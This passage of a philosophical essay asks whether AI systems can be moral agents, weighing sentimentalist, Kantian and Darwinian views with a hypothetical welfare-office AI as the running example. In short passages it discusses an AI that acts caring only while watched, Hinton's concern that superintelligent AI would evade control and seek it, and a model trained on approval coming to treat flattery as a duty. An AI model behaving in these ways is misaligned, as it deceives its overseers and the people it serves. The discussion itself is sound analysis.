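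Both sides have therefore looked at people whose feeling and reasoning aren't equally developed, most often psychopaths. Véliz uses them to answer the objection that algorithms lack moral agency only because they aren't intelligent enough yet. Some psychopaths have higher IQs than most people, but they show no real remorse or sympathy. They can report what others think is wrong without having any moral convictions of their own. Following the philosopher Neil Levy, she concludes that psychopaths aren't full moral agents, and that general intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee moral agency.

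But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so the example can't show that sentience is what matters. Véliz accepts this, and holds that sentience is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. A moral agent, she says, may also need emotions such as guilt and compassion, which only a sentient being can have. She suggests that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people, because the more callous ones tend to tolerate pain better. Pain tolerance is weak evidence for this, since many kind people also tolerate pain well.

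Rationalists explain psychopathy differently. The philosopher Heidi Maibom has argued that psychopaths are bad at practical reasoning in general. They act on impulse, wreck plans they care about, and stick with a strategy after it has stopped working. They may respond poorly to reasons of every kind, and moral reasons may only be the most noticeable case.

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett compares psychopaths with autistic people. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are feeling but are still conscientious, sometimes because they have worked out explicitly what fairness requires. Kennett argues that if empathy were what made someone a moral agent, they would be much less conscientious than they are. She thinks psychopaths fail morally because they lack a concern to act on reasons.

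A sentimentalist can reply that Maibom may have reversed cause and effect. A man who feels little fear or regret has little to keep next month's consequences in his mind, so his poor planning could be a result of his weak emotions. And if some psychopaths run a fraud patiently for years, poor reasoning can't be the whole explanation of their callousness. A sentimentalist can also answer Kennett's comparison, because failing to notice that a friend is upset is different from not minding once you know. An autistic man who is mortified to learn that he has hurt someone doesn't lack feeling. A strong concern for fairness also looks a lot like one of Hume's calm passions.

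This last reply seems right to the extent that Kennett's examples are all people with rich emotional lives. They show that moral agency doesn't require one particular kind of empathy, but not that it can exist without feeling. Experiments on psychopaths and on patients with brain injuries can help trace how emotion and judgement are connected, but the clearest test for rationalism would be a being that had no feelings and still did what it ought to because it saw that it ought to. No human being fits that description, but an AI system might, if we could be sure that it felt nothing and was acting for the right reason.

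### Hinton's maternal instincts

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has proposed giving machines an instinct to care for people. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* reports that he told the Ai4 industry conference on 12 August 2025 that we need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants." He expects AI systems to become much more intelligent than people and, according to eWeek's *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*, to find ways round our attempts to subdue them. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he therefore thinks keeping them permanently subservient won't work. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, presents the caring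 instinct as a way to counteract a system's drive to get more control.

The only example Hinton could give of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother and her baby, according to Fortune (2025). A mother gets up at three in the morning because she cares about her crying child, not because she is more intelligent than other adults.

Hinton's proposal assumes that caring is separable from intelligence. If greater intelligence brought concern for people with it, nobody would need to add any. Hume would have recognised the idea, since he listed kindness to children among the instincts that nature implants in us and that we mistake for reason. But the proposal also assumes that caring can be added on purpose. The sentimentalist argument doesn't support that, because caring could be separable from intelligence without anyone knowing how to produce it.

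Nobody knows how to give an AI a maternal instinct, or how to check that it has one. Human mothers didn't get theirs from a designer who defined caring. A developer who rewards a system for acting like a caring mother might produce a system that cares, or one that acts caring only while someone is watching. The difference might not show until the system had the power to do as it liked.

Fei-Fei Li, another computer scientist, objected at the same conference that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection has some force. Good mothers constantly and rightly overrule their babies, because babies don't know what is good for them. Adults kept in that position for life would be well looked after but would have lost control of their affairs. Hinton could reply that good mothers also want their children to become independent, but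 children do that by growing up to be their parents' equals, and he doesn't expect us to become AI's equals.

Fortune also notes that the proposal draws on ideals of traditional femininity. Fathers and adoptive parents care for children too, and some mothers don't, so "maternal" is a poor name for what Hinton wants. Maternal devotion is also a poor model of morality. A mother may lie, steal or push other children out of a queue for the sake of her own, and a bear that protects her cubs isn't a moral agent. Hume thought that a feeling counts as moral only when we consider someone's character in general, apart from our own interests, which is how we can respect an enemy's good qualities. A welfare system with a maternal devotion to the city's taxpayers might cut off every family it could. To be anything like a moral agent, it would need to be able to recognize that its devotion was making it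 unfair.

### Whether the concern must be conscious

Suppose engineers did give the welfare system a lasting concern for the people in its files, but the system feels nothing. The concern makes the system notice signs of hardship and check the evidence again before it stops a payment. It often outweighs the aim of saving money. It works the same way whether or not anyone is monitoring the system, and it extends to families the system has no instruction to protect.

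This concern would do most of what the passions do in Hume's account. His argument requires something that moves the agent and isn't a conclusion of reason, and he admitted that the calm passions produce little emotion. But he was describing creatures that feel, and he identified moral approval and disapproval with particular pleasures and pains. We can't tell whether he would have called the system's concern a passion or only something that behaves like one.

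People blame organisations that have no feelings of their own. If a company knowingly sells a dangerous heater, its customers may hold both the company and its directors responsible. A defender of Véliz's view can answer that a company acts only through people who feel, and that the welfare system contains no one who feels. Jen Semler, whose argument MINT Lab's *Paper* summarises, goes further and holds that even moral understanding is possible without consciousness.

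To exclude the system from moral agency, a sentimentalist has to argue, as Véliz does, that feeling provides an understanding of harm that concern without feeling could not. The claim that reason alone moves no one doesn't exclude the system, because something other than reason moves it.

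## The view that moral agency needs reason that governs itself

For Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, it wouldn't matter much whether the welfare system felt its concern for the family. In his view, a concern only inclines its owner to act in some way, whether or not it is felt. A moral agent has to be able to ask whether that inclination is a good reason to act, and then act on the answer.

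The most influential modern version of this idea comes from the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), she describes normative self-government, the capacity to be moved to do something by the thought that you ought to do it. She says this capacity concerns the form of moral motivation and not merely its content. A motive's content is what it aims at, such as feeding a hungry friend, and its form is how it moves someone, whether as an urge or as a conclusion about what she ought to do. Korsgaard thinks that biologists who look for the beginnings of morality in the helpfulness of apes have paid too little attention to form.

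*The Argument of Foundations I*, an article on Kant's ethics, explains that Kant wanted to show how an "ought" could both bind people and motivate them. A by-law can bind a person who has never heard of it, but it can't motivate her, and hunger motivates her without putting her under any obligation. Kant gives the example of a man who needs money and can get it only by promising to repay a loan, which he knows he can't do. He is inclined to make the promise, but he has enough conscience to ask whether it would be wrong. If he decides against it because he sees that it would be, he is motivated by the same thought that binds him.

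Korsgaard thinks this question arises for people because they are aware of their own motives. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel quotes her remark that we can attend to our own mental activities and so "distance ourselves from them, and … call them into question." A desire then doesn't settle what a person does, because she has to decide whether to act on it.

In *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, Korsgaard (2012) says that this capacity, rationality in Kant's sense, "is not the same thing as intelligence." Rationality is the ability to reflect on the reasons for one's beliefs and actions and to decide whether they are good ones. Intelligence, as Kohler (2021) summarises her view, is the ability to make new connections through learning. An animal can use it to choose between hiding places, but has no control over what makes hiding worthwhile. The welfare system could therefore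 be far more intelligent than the caseworker and still have no rationality in this sense. Reflecting on one's motives presumably takes some intelligence, since it requires the concepts of a motive and a reason, but the caseworker already has enough.

A mind can reach the right answer without governing itself. In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard (2009) distinguishes following a rational requirement, which means taking it as an instruction, from having attitudes that happen to conform to it. She also thinks that, in a sense, a person who believes he ought to do something really ought to do it, even if he has reasoned badly. So an official with poor judgement can be a moral agent, and a system might not be one even if its verdicts are always correct.

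### Three ways of sharing food

Suppose a chimpanzee gives half her figs to an old companion because she is attached to him. Ana, a neighbour of the family from the welfare office, brings them stew because she is fond of them. Ruth, who lives upstairs, finds the family noisy and doesn't much like them, but she brings stew too because she thinks that someone with food to spare shouldn't leave the children downstairs hungry.

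In all three cases somebody hungry gets fed, and Ana's motive looks more like the chimpanzee's than like Ruth's. But suppose Ana and the chimpanzee each fall out with their friend. If the chimpanzee's attachment fades, she simply keeps her figs. Ana can ask herself whether a row about parking is a good reason to let children go without dinner. If she decides it isn't and takes the stew down anyway, she is doing what Ruth does. If she stays at home, the family can fairly reproach her, whereas reproaching the chimpanzee would be pointless.

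Kant thought that helping from sympathy alone, however amiable, has no true moral worth. Many readers find this cold, and most of us would rather have Ana as a neighbor than Ruth. But Kant's claim doesn't make affection a fault, and one person can be moved by both sympathy and duty. His worry is that someone moved only by affection doesn't examine what they are helping with. The fondness that makes Ana cook for the father might also make her lie to the police for him after he has beaten someone up. In *Does the Origin of Normativity Stem from the Internalization of Dominance Hierarchies?*, Mihailov (2015) gives the Kantian point that someone can relieve another person's distress out of sympathy without being moved by what makes the help required.

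Whether an act has moral worth is separate from whether the one who does it is a moral agent. Even when Ana acts purely from affection, she is as much a moral agent as Ruth, because she can question that affection.

Sentimentalists and Kantians both believe in a difference in kind, but they disagree about where it lies. For a sentimentalist such as Véliz, the chimpanzee and the two women share something essential because they all feel, while the welfare system lacks the feeling that moral agency requires. A Kantian would separate the two women from the chimpanzee, and would group the welfare system with the women only if it could govern itself. On this view, even a kind instinct is not yet moral, including the maternal instinct that Hinton wants to build. Kant did think that feeling plays a part in moral action, because moral people feel respect for the moral law. But he held that reason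 itself produces this feeling, so a being wouldn't need to have it beforehand.

Kant concluded from his view that humans may treat animals as tools. He imagined this beginning when the first human being told a sheep that its pelt was meant for him. Korsgaard argues instead that Kant's own principles require us to treat animals as ends in themselves, although they can't owe us anything in return. On her account, self-government determines who is a moral agent but doesn't settle who is a moral patient.

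### Where self-government might have come from

If people have this capacity and no other animal does, they differ in kind from other animals by Adler's definition. The difference need not be radical, though, and Korsgaard has suggested how the capacity might have developed from something animals already do.

Korsgaard's suggestion, which draws on Nietzsche and Freud, starts with dominance. A low-ranking animal often gives way to a high-ranking one without a fight or even a threat, and she thinks this looks a lot like recognising authority. A well-trained dog, in her view, obeys because it recognises a relationship, not because it is afraid. She speculates that our ancestors became rational when individuals began to dominate themselves by holding back their own instincts. This made them more aware of their own minds, and once they were aware of their motives, they needed a way to decide which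 to act on.

Mihailov accepts that self-government needs an explanation but doubts that dominance explains it. In one experiment he describes, researchers shut the top-ranking male in a transparent box. The lower-ranking males stayed away from the females while he could see them, although he couldn't have attacked anyone. When the researchers took him away, the others began mating at once. Studies have likewise found that dogs' "guilty" looks depend on what their owners do, not on whether the dogs have broken a rule. Young rhesus monkeys ignore rank until their third or fourth year, when they learn it mainly from being punished. Mihailov concludes that the animals are responding to power. He would look for the origin of normative motivation in modern humans' unusual ability to collaborate.

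The experiment with the box counts against Korsgaard's claim that dominance already resembles authority, because respect that ends when the dominant monkey leaves isn't much like a sense of obligation. It counts less against her main idea, because she was describing what happened when our ancestors turned dominance inward, which the monkeys haven't done. On either account, self-government developed from ordinary abilities that became stronger or combined in a new way. The difference between Ruth and the chimpanzee would then be superficial in Adler's sense, even if it matters a great deal, and nothing would rule out a machine acquiring the same capacity in another way.

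### A layer on top, or a change all the way down

Whether a machine could have the capacity may also depend on how reason is related to the rest of the mind. The philosopher Matthew Boyle distinguishes two accounts in *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2012). On an additive theory, we can explain perceiving and wanting without mentioning reason, and then add reason as a separate power that monitors and regulates them. Ruth's thirst is the same sort of state as a dog's, but she can also use reason to decide whether to act on it. On a transformative theory, which Boyle prefers, the power to reason changes what perceiving and wanting are, so Ruth already experiences her thirst as a possible reason to drink.

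Boyle thinks additive theories face two problems that also troubled Descartes, who divided people into a mind and a body. The Interaction Problem is that if reason and desire are independent, it is hard to see how reason could guide desire in the right way, instead of just overpowering it from outside as a stronger desire would. The Unity Problem is that the inspector would have no right to call the animal it supervises "I", yet Ruth is speaking about herself when she says that she is thirsty.

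Not everyone agrees that reason shapes even perception and bodily skill. *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, included the argument that if other animals don't perceive in precisely the sense in which we do, they don't perceive at all. It would be implausible to say that of an owl. Ward writes in *Transformative Embodied Cognition* that many theories of how the mind depends on the body also treat reasoning as a separate layer on top of bodily skill, though he thinks this is a mistake.

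Additive theories more easily allow for a machine that reasons but has none of the animal abilities, because if reason is a separate layer, engineers might in principle build it alone. But a machine with no inclinations would have no motives to question, so it would need a substitute for desire, such as the welfare system's aim of saving the city money. The system could then ask whether saving money was a good enough reason to stop a payment.

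If the transformative account is right, human reason is a way of seeing, wanting and acting that belongs to a certain kind of animal, so a machine couldn't copy it as a separate layer. A machine that produced the same arguments without seeing, wanting or acting in this way would have something other than human reason. The account doesn't rule out that this could support moral agency, since it describes rational animals and a machine isn't an animal.

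Kant said that the moral law holds for all rational beings, not only humans. A perfectly good will, such as God's, has no contrary inclinations and would always act well. He thought the word "ought" would not apply to such a will, because it applies only to beings that can want the wrong thing. A welfare system that had been inclined to close cases might then be a better candidate for self-government than one that had only ever been inclined towards fairness.

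### Whether a machine's aims could be its own

Paul Formosa, a philosopher in this tradition who has written a book on Kantian ethics, allows that an artificial system might qualify, though only in a limited way and not yet. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) treats autonomy as a spectrum. It runs from a self-driving car, which finds its own route without a human at the controls, to a mature adult who sets her own goals, has a decent range of options, and can examine and revise the values that guide her choices. Those values must also be her own and not the product of manipulation or oppression.

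Formosa and colleagues place current AI systems near the bottom. They compare these systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes a system's values from outside and the system can't critically revise them. The comparison is a good one, but it also gives a reason to doubt the low placement. People who grow up under oppression are usually still moral agents, and some come to reject what they learned. Nobody chooses her first values, so this objection to AI moral agency has to rest on a system's inability to revise its values, not on the fact that training supplied them.

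Their description of AI systems as working within "pre-programmed objectives" fits a route planner but is a poor description of a large language model, whose answers can change when a user argues with it. The change usually ends with the conversation, however, because the conversation doesn't alter the model itself. A person who gave up a prejudice every morning and woke up with it again the next day would have only a weak form of self-government. A lasting memory might help, provided that the system acted on what it remembered.

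Formosa and colleagues envisage an artificial moral agent that could analyse complex situations, weigh competing principles and reach ethically grounded decisions in many kinds of new case. In their example, a toaster with a warning light that its designers added for safety isn't a moral agent. A toaster that switched on the light because it had deliberated about its duty to warn people would be closer, but it still wouldn't count because it could do so little else. They think the most promising design combines explicit principles with learning from examples, much as developers already do when they train a model on text and then correct its answers against written rules. Such a system might deliberate enough to be a limited moral agent without being conscious, though they admit that it might only be matching patterns.

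They add that a system like this could be a moral agent without being a moral patient, because they think only a conscious being can be wronged. A stricter Kantian can't easily accept this. For Kant, the capacity for moral choice is what makes a being an end in itself, which others may not treat merely as a tool. If the welfare system really governed itself by what it judged it ought to do, the city would have to ask whether it was entitled to own the system. A Kantian who finds that question absurd has a reason to doubt that Formosa's limited agent governs itself.

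### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that large language models aren't moral agents even to a limited degree. A model produces text one piece at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and a procedure then picks one, often partly at random. Suppose the welfare system has read the family's file and its decision depends on a single word, with a probability of 60% for "stop" and 40% for "continue". If the office ran the same file through the system a hundred times, the family would lose its payments in about sixty of the runs.

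Keshet argues that randomness isn't authorship, so the system isn't free just because it could have decided otherwise. The way engineers control the randomness supports him, because they can change how often the system says "stop" without changing the file or the system's assessment of it. They do this by adjusting a setting called the temperature. Lowering it makes likely words even more likely. Halving it from its standard value raises the chance of "stop" from 60% to about 69%, and at zero the system says "stop" every time.

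But this point proves little by itself, because even at the zero setting, with the randomness gone, one can still ask whether the calculation that favoured "stop" was a judgement about reasons. Keshet thinks it wasn't. In his view, responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to something, which means that its thoughts must have a meaning for the agent itself and that it must be able to take its actions as its own. A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, but a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only broken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. He thinks a model's words are like the thermometer's reading. He thinks the same of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since they produce the reasoning in the same way. Generating several answers and keeping the most common one, as some methods do, isn't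 deliberation either.

Keshet answers compatibilists that a model doesn't respond to reasons because statistical correlations govern its behaviour. That isn't enough to show it, since electrical signals govern the caseworker's behaviour and she still responds to reasons. Keshet accepts that meaning may have a physical basis, so he needs to explain why a statistical process couldn't provide one. His explanation is that models learn from text, without any contact with the things the text is about. But he also says that models don't sample their own outputs during training, whereas developers now routinely have a model generate answers and adjust it according to how well the answers score. A model trained this way learns from the results of what it produces as well as from text that people wrote, though this doesn't give it commitments.

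His observation about promises is stronger. A model may generate a statement for one user that people ought to keep their promises, and a justification for another user for breaking them, without treating either as binding on itself. People contradict themselves too, but a colleague who is reminded of what she said on Monday has to defend it or take it back. A Kantian should take this difference seriously, because a law that someone gives herself and then ignores whenever the subject changes hardly functions as a law. Still, the objection is to how models behave over time, and better-designed systems might avoid it.

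Suppose the welfare system notices from its records that it interprets ambiguous files against families whenever the budget is tight. It judges that a tight budget is not evidence of fraud, so it stops considering the budget when it reads files and reopens the old cases, although this makes its savings look worse. That resembles what Ana does when she takes the stew down after the row. A sceptic will say that the developers have only trained in a second inclination, to correct for bias, that is stronger than the inclination to save money. The sceptic may be right, but the same doubt arises about people. Kant conceded that experience can never establish with certainty that anyone has acted purely from duty, since they may have had a hidden selfish motive, so he can't demand that certainty about a machine.

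### Acting without thinking

A man sees a child fall into a canal and jumps in after her without first examining his motives. We would think less of him if he stopped to examine them. Much of what people do for one another is similarly unreflective. The primatologist Frans de Waal traces human morality back to sympathy, which he thinks developed gradually into targeted helping and an understanding of what others need. If the man acts morally without reflecting, it seems arbitrary to deny that an ape acting on the same impulse also acts morally.

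Rowlands takes the objection further by arguing that animals can act for moral reasons. An animal's distress at another's suffering can be a response to what is actually bad about the situation, whether or not the animal can think about its own distress. He also doubts that reflection gives people the control that Kantians expect from it. If Ana's affection controls her, her second thoughts about it might control her too, since they also come from a character and an upbringing she didn't choose. Rowlands uses the phrase "miracle of the meta" for the belief that thinking about our motives frees us from them.

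Korsgaard's answer to the canal case is that a being who is aware of the grounds of her actions can't act without endorsing those grounds as good enough. She defines a reason as a ground that someone has endorsed. If her claim is right, the man's endorsement was part of his jumping, not an extra step that he skipped. He knew why he was jumping, and if he had noticed a film crew and a stuntwoman in a wetsuit, he would have stayed on the bank. Unlike the ape, he can explain afterwards that he jumped because the child was drowning, and he can consider whether that was a good reason.

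The claim that people always endorse what they act on is too strong. A smoker may light a cigarette while saying, apparently sincerely, that there is nothing to be said for smoking it. Korsgaard has to explain such cases as self-deception, which fits some smokers but surely not all. She would do better to claim that people can act on a motive without endorsing it, but that others can fairly ask them to answer for it because they are able to question it. This weaker claim also answers much of Rowlands's worry, since it requires only that reflecting on reasons can change what a person does, not that reflection can free her from her own character.

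Once the claim is put this way, Rowlands and Korsgaard disagree less than they seem to about moral agency. Rowlands thinks the gorilla who carried the child to safety acted morally, and Korsgaard would deny it. But Rowlands doesn't hold the gorilla answerable, so he too must think that being answerable takes more than a kind impulse. *Monkeys, Men, and Moral Responsibility* offers another account of what more it takes. It criticises de Waal for stressing what we inherited from other primates at the expense of what changed, and identifies the ability to regulate one's emotions as the change that matters most for responsibility. That ability looks more like a matter of degree than the one Korsgaard requires, since a five-year-old has some of it and adults have less of it when they are tired.

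The canal case also applies to machines. Like the rescuer, a system that acts without deliberating can still govern itself, provided that it would have stopped if there had been a good reason to. Writing three pages of moral reasoning before every decision brings a system no closer to governing itself if it would have made the same decision regardless of what it wrote.

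## The view that moral sense grows out of ordinary abilities

In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin quoted Kant's question about where the thought of duty comes from and tried to answer it as a naturalist. He accepted that conscience is by far the most important difference between people and other animals, but concluded that the difference between their minds, great as it is, "certainly is one of degree and not of kind." Other animals have memory, attention, curiosity and some reason, and Darwin thought conscience grows out of such abilities once they become strong enough in the right sort of creature.

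### How a conscience could develop

The process starts with social instincts. Social animals enjoy one another's company, feel some sympathy and help each other. Darwin describes a small monkey at the Zoological Gardens that was terrified of the baboon in its compartment. When the baboon attacked their keeper, the monkey screamed and bit it until the man got away.

Memory then turns these instincts into something like remorse. Concern for companions is always present, whereas hunger and anger are strong for a while but hard to recall vividly once they pass. Darwin's example is a mother swallow that abandons her late brood because the urge to migrate becomes too strong. By the time she lands, the urge has gone. Darwin thought that if she had a human memory, she would be in agony, unable to stop picturing her chicks dying of cold and hunger. A person in her position resolves to act differently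 next time, and Darwin called this conscience.

Language lets a community express what it wants from its members, and public opinion becomes a guide to conduct. It guides only those who care what others think of them, and Darwin again attributes this concern to sympathy. Finally, habit strengthens the social instincts and obedience to the community, until a hungry man no longer considers stealing.

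The weak point in Darwin's argument is his claim that selfish passions fade and social ones last. A man who has hated his brother for thirty years may spare him in a moment of pity and regret sparing him for the rest of his life. By Darwin's reasoning, the lasting hatred should feel like duty and the pity like temptation. Darwin could answer that the man's neighbours would condemn the revenge, but some would admire it. Darwin himself describes a man in Western Australia who believed he owed it to his dead wife to kill a woman from a distant tribe, and who wasted away until he had done it.

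Darwin has therefore explained how people come to feel that they ought to do something, but he has not shown whether they are right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, scientists who study how morality evolved usually try to explain the feeling, while philosophers usually want to know whether it is correct. Korsgaard makes a related complaint that biologists attend to the content of moral motives and neglect their form, though Darwin does try to explain why one motive seems to have authority over another.

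### What other animals have

Frans de Waal spent much of his career on Darwin's first step. In one experiment, he and Sarah Brosnan taught capuchin monkeys to exchange tokens for slices of cucumber. A monkey that saw its neighbour get a grape for the same token often refused the cucumber. Researchers still disagree about whether the monkeys object to unfairness or are just disappointed not to get the grape. Either way, the monkey is protesting about getting too little, whereas people sometimes protest that they have received too much.

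De Waal used such evidence to argue against the idea that morality is a thin cultural veneer over a selfish nature. But he thought that human morality also includes judging conduct from an impartial point of view, which goes beyond anything other animals do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction, classing sympathy without any judgement about how one ought to behave as "proto-morality".

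Darwin defined a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them. He saw no reason to think that any animal except humans can do this, so in his view a Newfoundland dog that drags a child out of the water hasn't acted morally. A man who jumps in without thinking has acted morally, because a moral being's impulsive acts count as well as its considered ones.

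Darwin's view that people are moral beings and dogs are not looks inconsistent with his claim that minds differ only in degree. By Adler's definition, a trait that people have and dogs lack entirely is a difference in kind. But Darwin thought the moral sense came from stronger memory and reasoning, which would make the difference superficial. His actual disagreement with Adler was about whether the difference is radical.

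### Intelligent bees and intelligent machines

Darwin thought that other intelligent social animals might have a different conscience from ours. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. He thought a bee with a human intellect would have a conscience, because it would feel some of its instincts as more lasting than others, but it would feel that the right thing to do was to act as bees do.

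The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder solution. Darwin replied that human societies had often dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. Sidgwick's objection deserves a better answer, because a bee that can ask what the killing is for might find another way to protect the hive. Darwin should have been sympathetic to that argument, since he thought reason had helped people extend their concern from the tribe to the nation, and that only an artificial barrier then kept it from reaching all of humanity. An intelligent creature's moral views start from its instincts, but it can change them by reasoning.

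Darwin's main claim was that any animal "endowed with well-marked social instincts" would inevitably acquire a conscience if its intellect became about as developed as ours. He did not claim that intellect alone would produce a conscience.

The welfare system has something like three of Darwin's four ingredients. It keeps a record of every decision, it learned language from an enormous amount of human praise and blame, and its training has given it habits. Suppose it cuts off an honest family in March to meet a savings target for that month. In April the target no longer applies but the record remains, which leaves the system in the swallow's situation when she lands. The swallow would suffer because her maternal instinct had outlasted the journey, but the system's record would only be data unless the system also had some lasting concern for the family.

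Darwin describes a human being in roughly this condition. He calls someone "essentially a bad man" if he has no sympathy and his bad desires are as strong when he remembers them as when he felt them. Only fear of punishment and a belief that treating others well serves his own interests in the long run can restrain him. The comparison is imperfect because the machine may have no selfish desires to restrain.

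Darwin's reasoning doesn't depend on where the social instincts come from, however. He attributed them mostly to natural selection, but a lasting concern for others that engineers had trained into a system could play the same part. (Véliz and her critics disagree about whether the system would also have to feel the dissatisfaction.) The system's conscience would then depend on what the engineers had trained into it, which might not be what they intended. Developers often train language models on people's approval of their answers. If a system's most persistent tendency were to please whoever it was talking to, it might treat flattering people as a duty and telling them unwelcome truths as wrong.

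### Ayala's three abilities

The evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala argued in 2010 that people have a capacity for ethics because they can foresee the consequences of their actions, judge those consequences good or bad, and choose between courses of action. Santa Clara University's *biological evolution and moral conscience*, a report of one of his talks, links the first ability to toolmaking. Someone who shapes a stone into a blade has to have cutting in mind before the blade exists. Ayala linked the second ability to sorting things into categories, which is associated with language.

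On his account, natural selection favoured these abilities because intelligence is useful, and the capacity for ethics arose as a by-product. Particular moral codes come from culture, just as people are born able to learn language but have to learn a particular one.

A chimpanzee that strips a twig to fish for termites shows some foresight. Ayala thought that such abilities develop gradually, but that the capacity for ethics appears only when they pass a threshold. If he is right, humans differ from chimpanzees in kind, because only humans have this capacity, but the difference is superficial, because it comes from having more of the same abilities.

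A machine could meet Ayala's conditions for a moral sense more easily than Darwin's, because none of Ayala's three abilities involves sympathy, companions or parents. The welfare system can forecast that a family will lose its home, rank that outcome against others, and pick one of several responses. If it did all of this as well as a person, it would seem to qualify, whatever its history. Ayala may not have intended this, since he was writing about humans and in the talk cited Darwin's idea that any intelligent *social* animal will have morality.

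Ayala's argument needs more work on the second ability, evaluating. A chess program also foresees consequences, evaluates them and chooses, but nobody thinks it has a capacity for ethics. Ayala asks for too little if "evaluating" only means ranking outcomes, but if it means seeing an act as morally wrong, he assumes what he set out to explain. He could say that "wrong" is one more category, which people learn to apply to acts as they learn to apply "edible" to plants. That would explain how people come to label acts, but not why they care about the label, since a person can label a plant edible without wanting to eat it. Darwin's explanation of why they care is the condition that Ayala leaves out.

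The by-product view also allows for instinct to influence human moral judgements. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even if the capacity to judge is a side effect of intelligence, evolved emotions may have shaped what people judge to be wrong for as long as they have made moral judgements. If so, a language model that learned from human writing would have picked up judgements shaped by anger, disgust and love for one's children, whether or not it has those emotions itself.

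### Whether Darwin was mistaken

Both accounts assume that human intelligence is continuous with that of other animals. In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), the psychologists Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue that it isn't. They focus on relational reasoning, the ability to compare relations rather than things. For example, preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, even though the animals don't look alike and neither do their homes. Penn and colleagues think that only humans can do this systematically, and that the ability underlies much else that seems special about us, including reasoning about causes and about what others are thinking.

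If they are right, this ability probably matters to morality. When the caseworker asks how she would like it if an official stopped her wages on such weak evidence, she is mapping one relation onto another. The golden rule requires the same step, and Darwin thought the social instincts, with the help of an active intellect, would lead to that rule.

The usual test of relational reasoning in animals shows a sample such as AA and rewards the animal for choosing BB over CD. If the sample is EF, the animal should choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons and pigeons have all passed some version. But Penn and colleagues argue that an animal could pass by judging how varied each display looks, without any idea of sameness. A standard measure of variety is entropy, which for *n* icons that are all different is log₂ *n* bits:

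| Display | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 16 identical icons | 0 bits |
| 16 different icons | 4 bits |
| 2 identical icons | 0 bits |
| 2 different icons | 1 bit |

An animal that relied on variety should easily tell 16 different icons from 16 identical ones. With two icons, it should still recognise a matching pair, which has no variety, but it should have trouble with a differing pair, because the pair's 1 bit of variety is much closer to zero than the 4 bits in 16 different icons. Someone who understood "same" and "different" would find two icons as easy as 16.

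Fagot and colleagues had found this in 2001 with two baboons and two people. All four learned the task with 16 icons and could do it with new icons. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still did as well on "same" trials but fell to chance on "different" ones.

The result fits the prediction very closely, but it comes from only two baboons. In another experiment, three orangutans and a gorilla passed a two-item version without any language training, which is harder to explain if apes rely on variety and find small amounts of it hard to detect. Penn and colleagues reply that matching the amount of variety would still be enough to pass. That is a good reason not to conclude that the apes understood sameness, but it isn't evidence that they didn't. Penn and colleagues go further than calling the case for animal relational reasoning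 unproven. They say there is "compelling evidence of an absence", but a test that an animal could pass in either of two ways can't provide such evidence.

The psychologist Wasserman, whose work on pigeons and baboons had supplied some of their evidence, was one of their critics. His *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008) suggests that they may be too quick to dismiss what animals can do. Nobody knows which early experiences lead to relational thought in children, and he thinks that animals given those experiences might develop more of it. This seems fair, since by the age of four a child has heard adults use the words "same" and "different" many times, and a laboratory baboon has had no comparable experience.

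It is also unclear how far Penn and colleagues disagree with Darwin. Their abstract describes a "discontinuity in the degree" to which humans and other animals approximate a physical symbol system, which manipulates symbols by rules, as a computer program does. That sounds like a large jump on a single scale. Later they say that only humans have the necessary processes, which is a difference in kind. The two statements are compatible if the processes appear once something else passes a threshold. Penn and colleagues accept that evolution leaves no unbridgeable gaps, and suggest that the new abilities were grafted onto an older kind of mind. Darwin allowed for something similar. He doubted that general concepts belong only to humans, but added that if they do, they are probably a by-product of other highly developed faculties.

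### Analogies in language models

Holyoak later found signs of relational reasoning in a large language model, which he might not have expected in 2008. In 2023 he, Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as university students or better on most of a set of analogy problems, although nobody had trained it specifically for them. Some of the problems were puzzles about strings of letters, such as what *ijkl* should change to if *abcd* changes to *abce*.

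Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the model was relying on familiarity with similar puzzles, so they invented alphabets with the letters in a different order. People who saw the new order could still solve most of the puzzles, but GPT models did much worse. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new puzzles require careful counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models were known to do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs to do the counting, it performed about as well as people. The exchange continued into 2025.

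Letting the model use a program seems reasonable, since many people would count on their fingers, and the model still had to work out which relation to look for. But Lewis and Mitchell were asking whether a simpler trick could explain the successes, as Penn and colleagues had asked about baboons. Models released since then are much more capable than GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the failures on scrambled alphabets are poor evidence about AI systems in 2026. Better scores alone wouldn't answer their question either, because a larger model may also have more tricks available.

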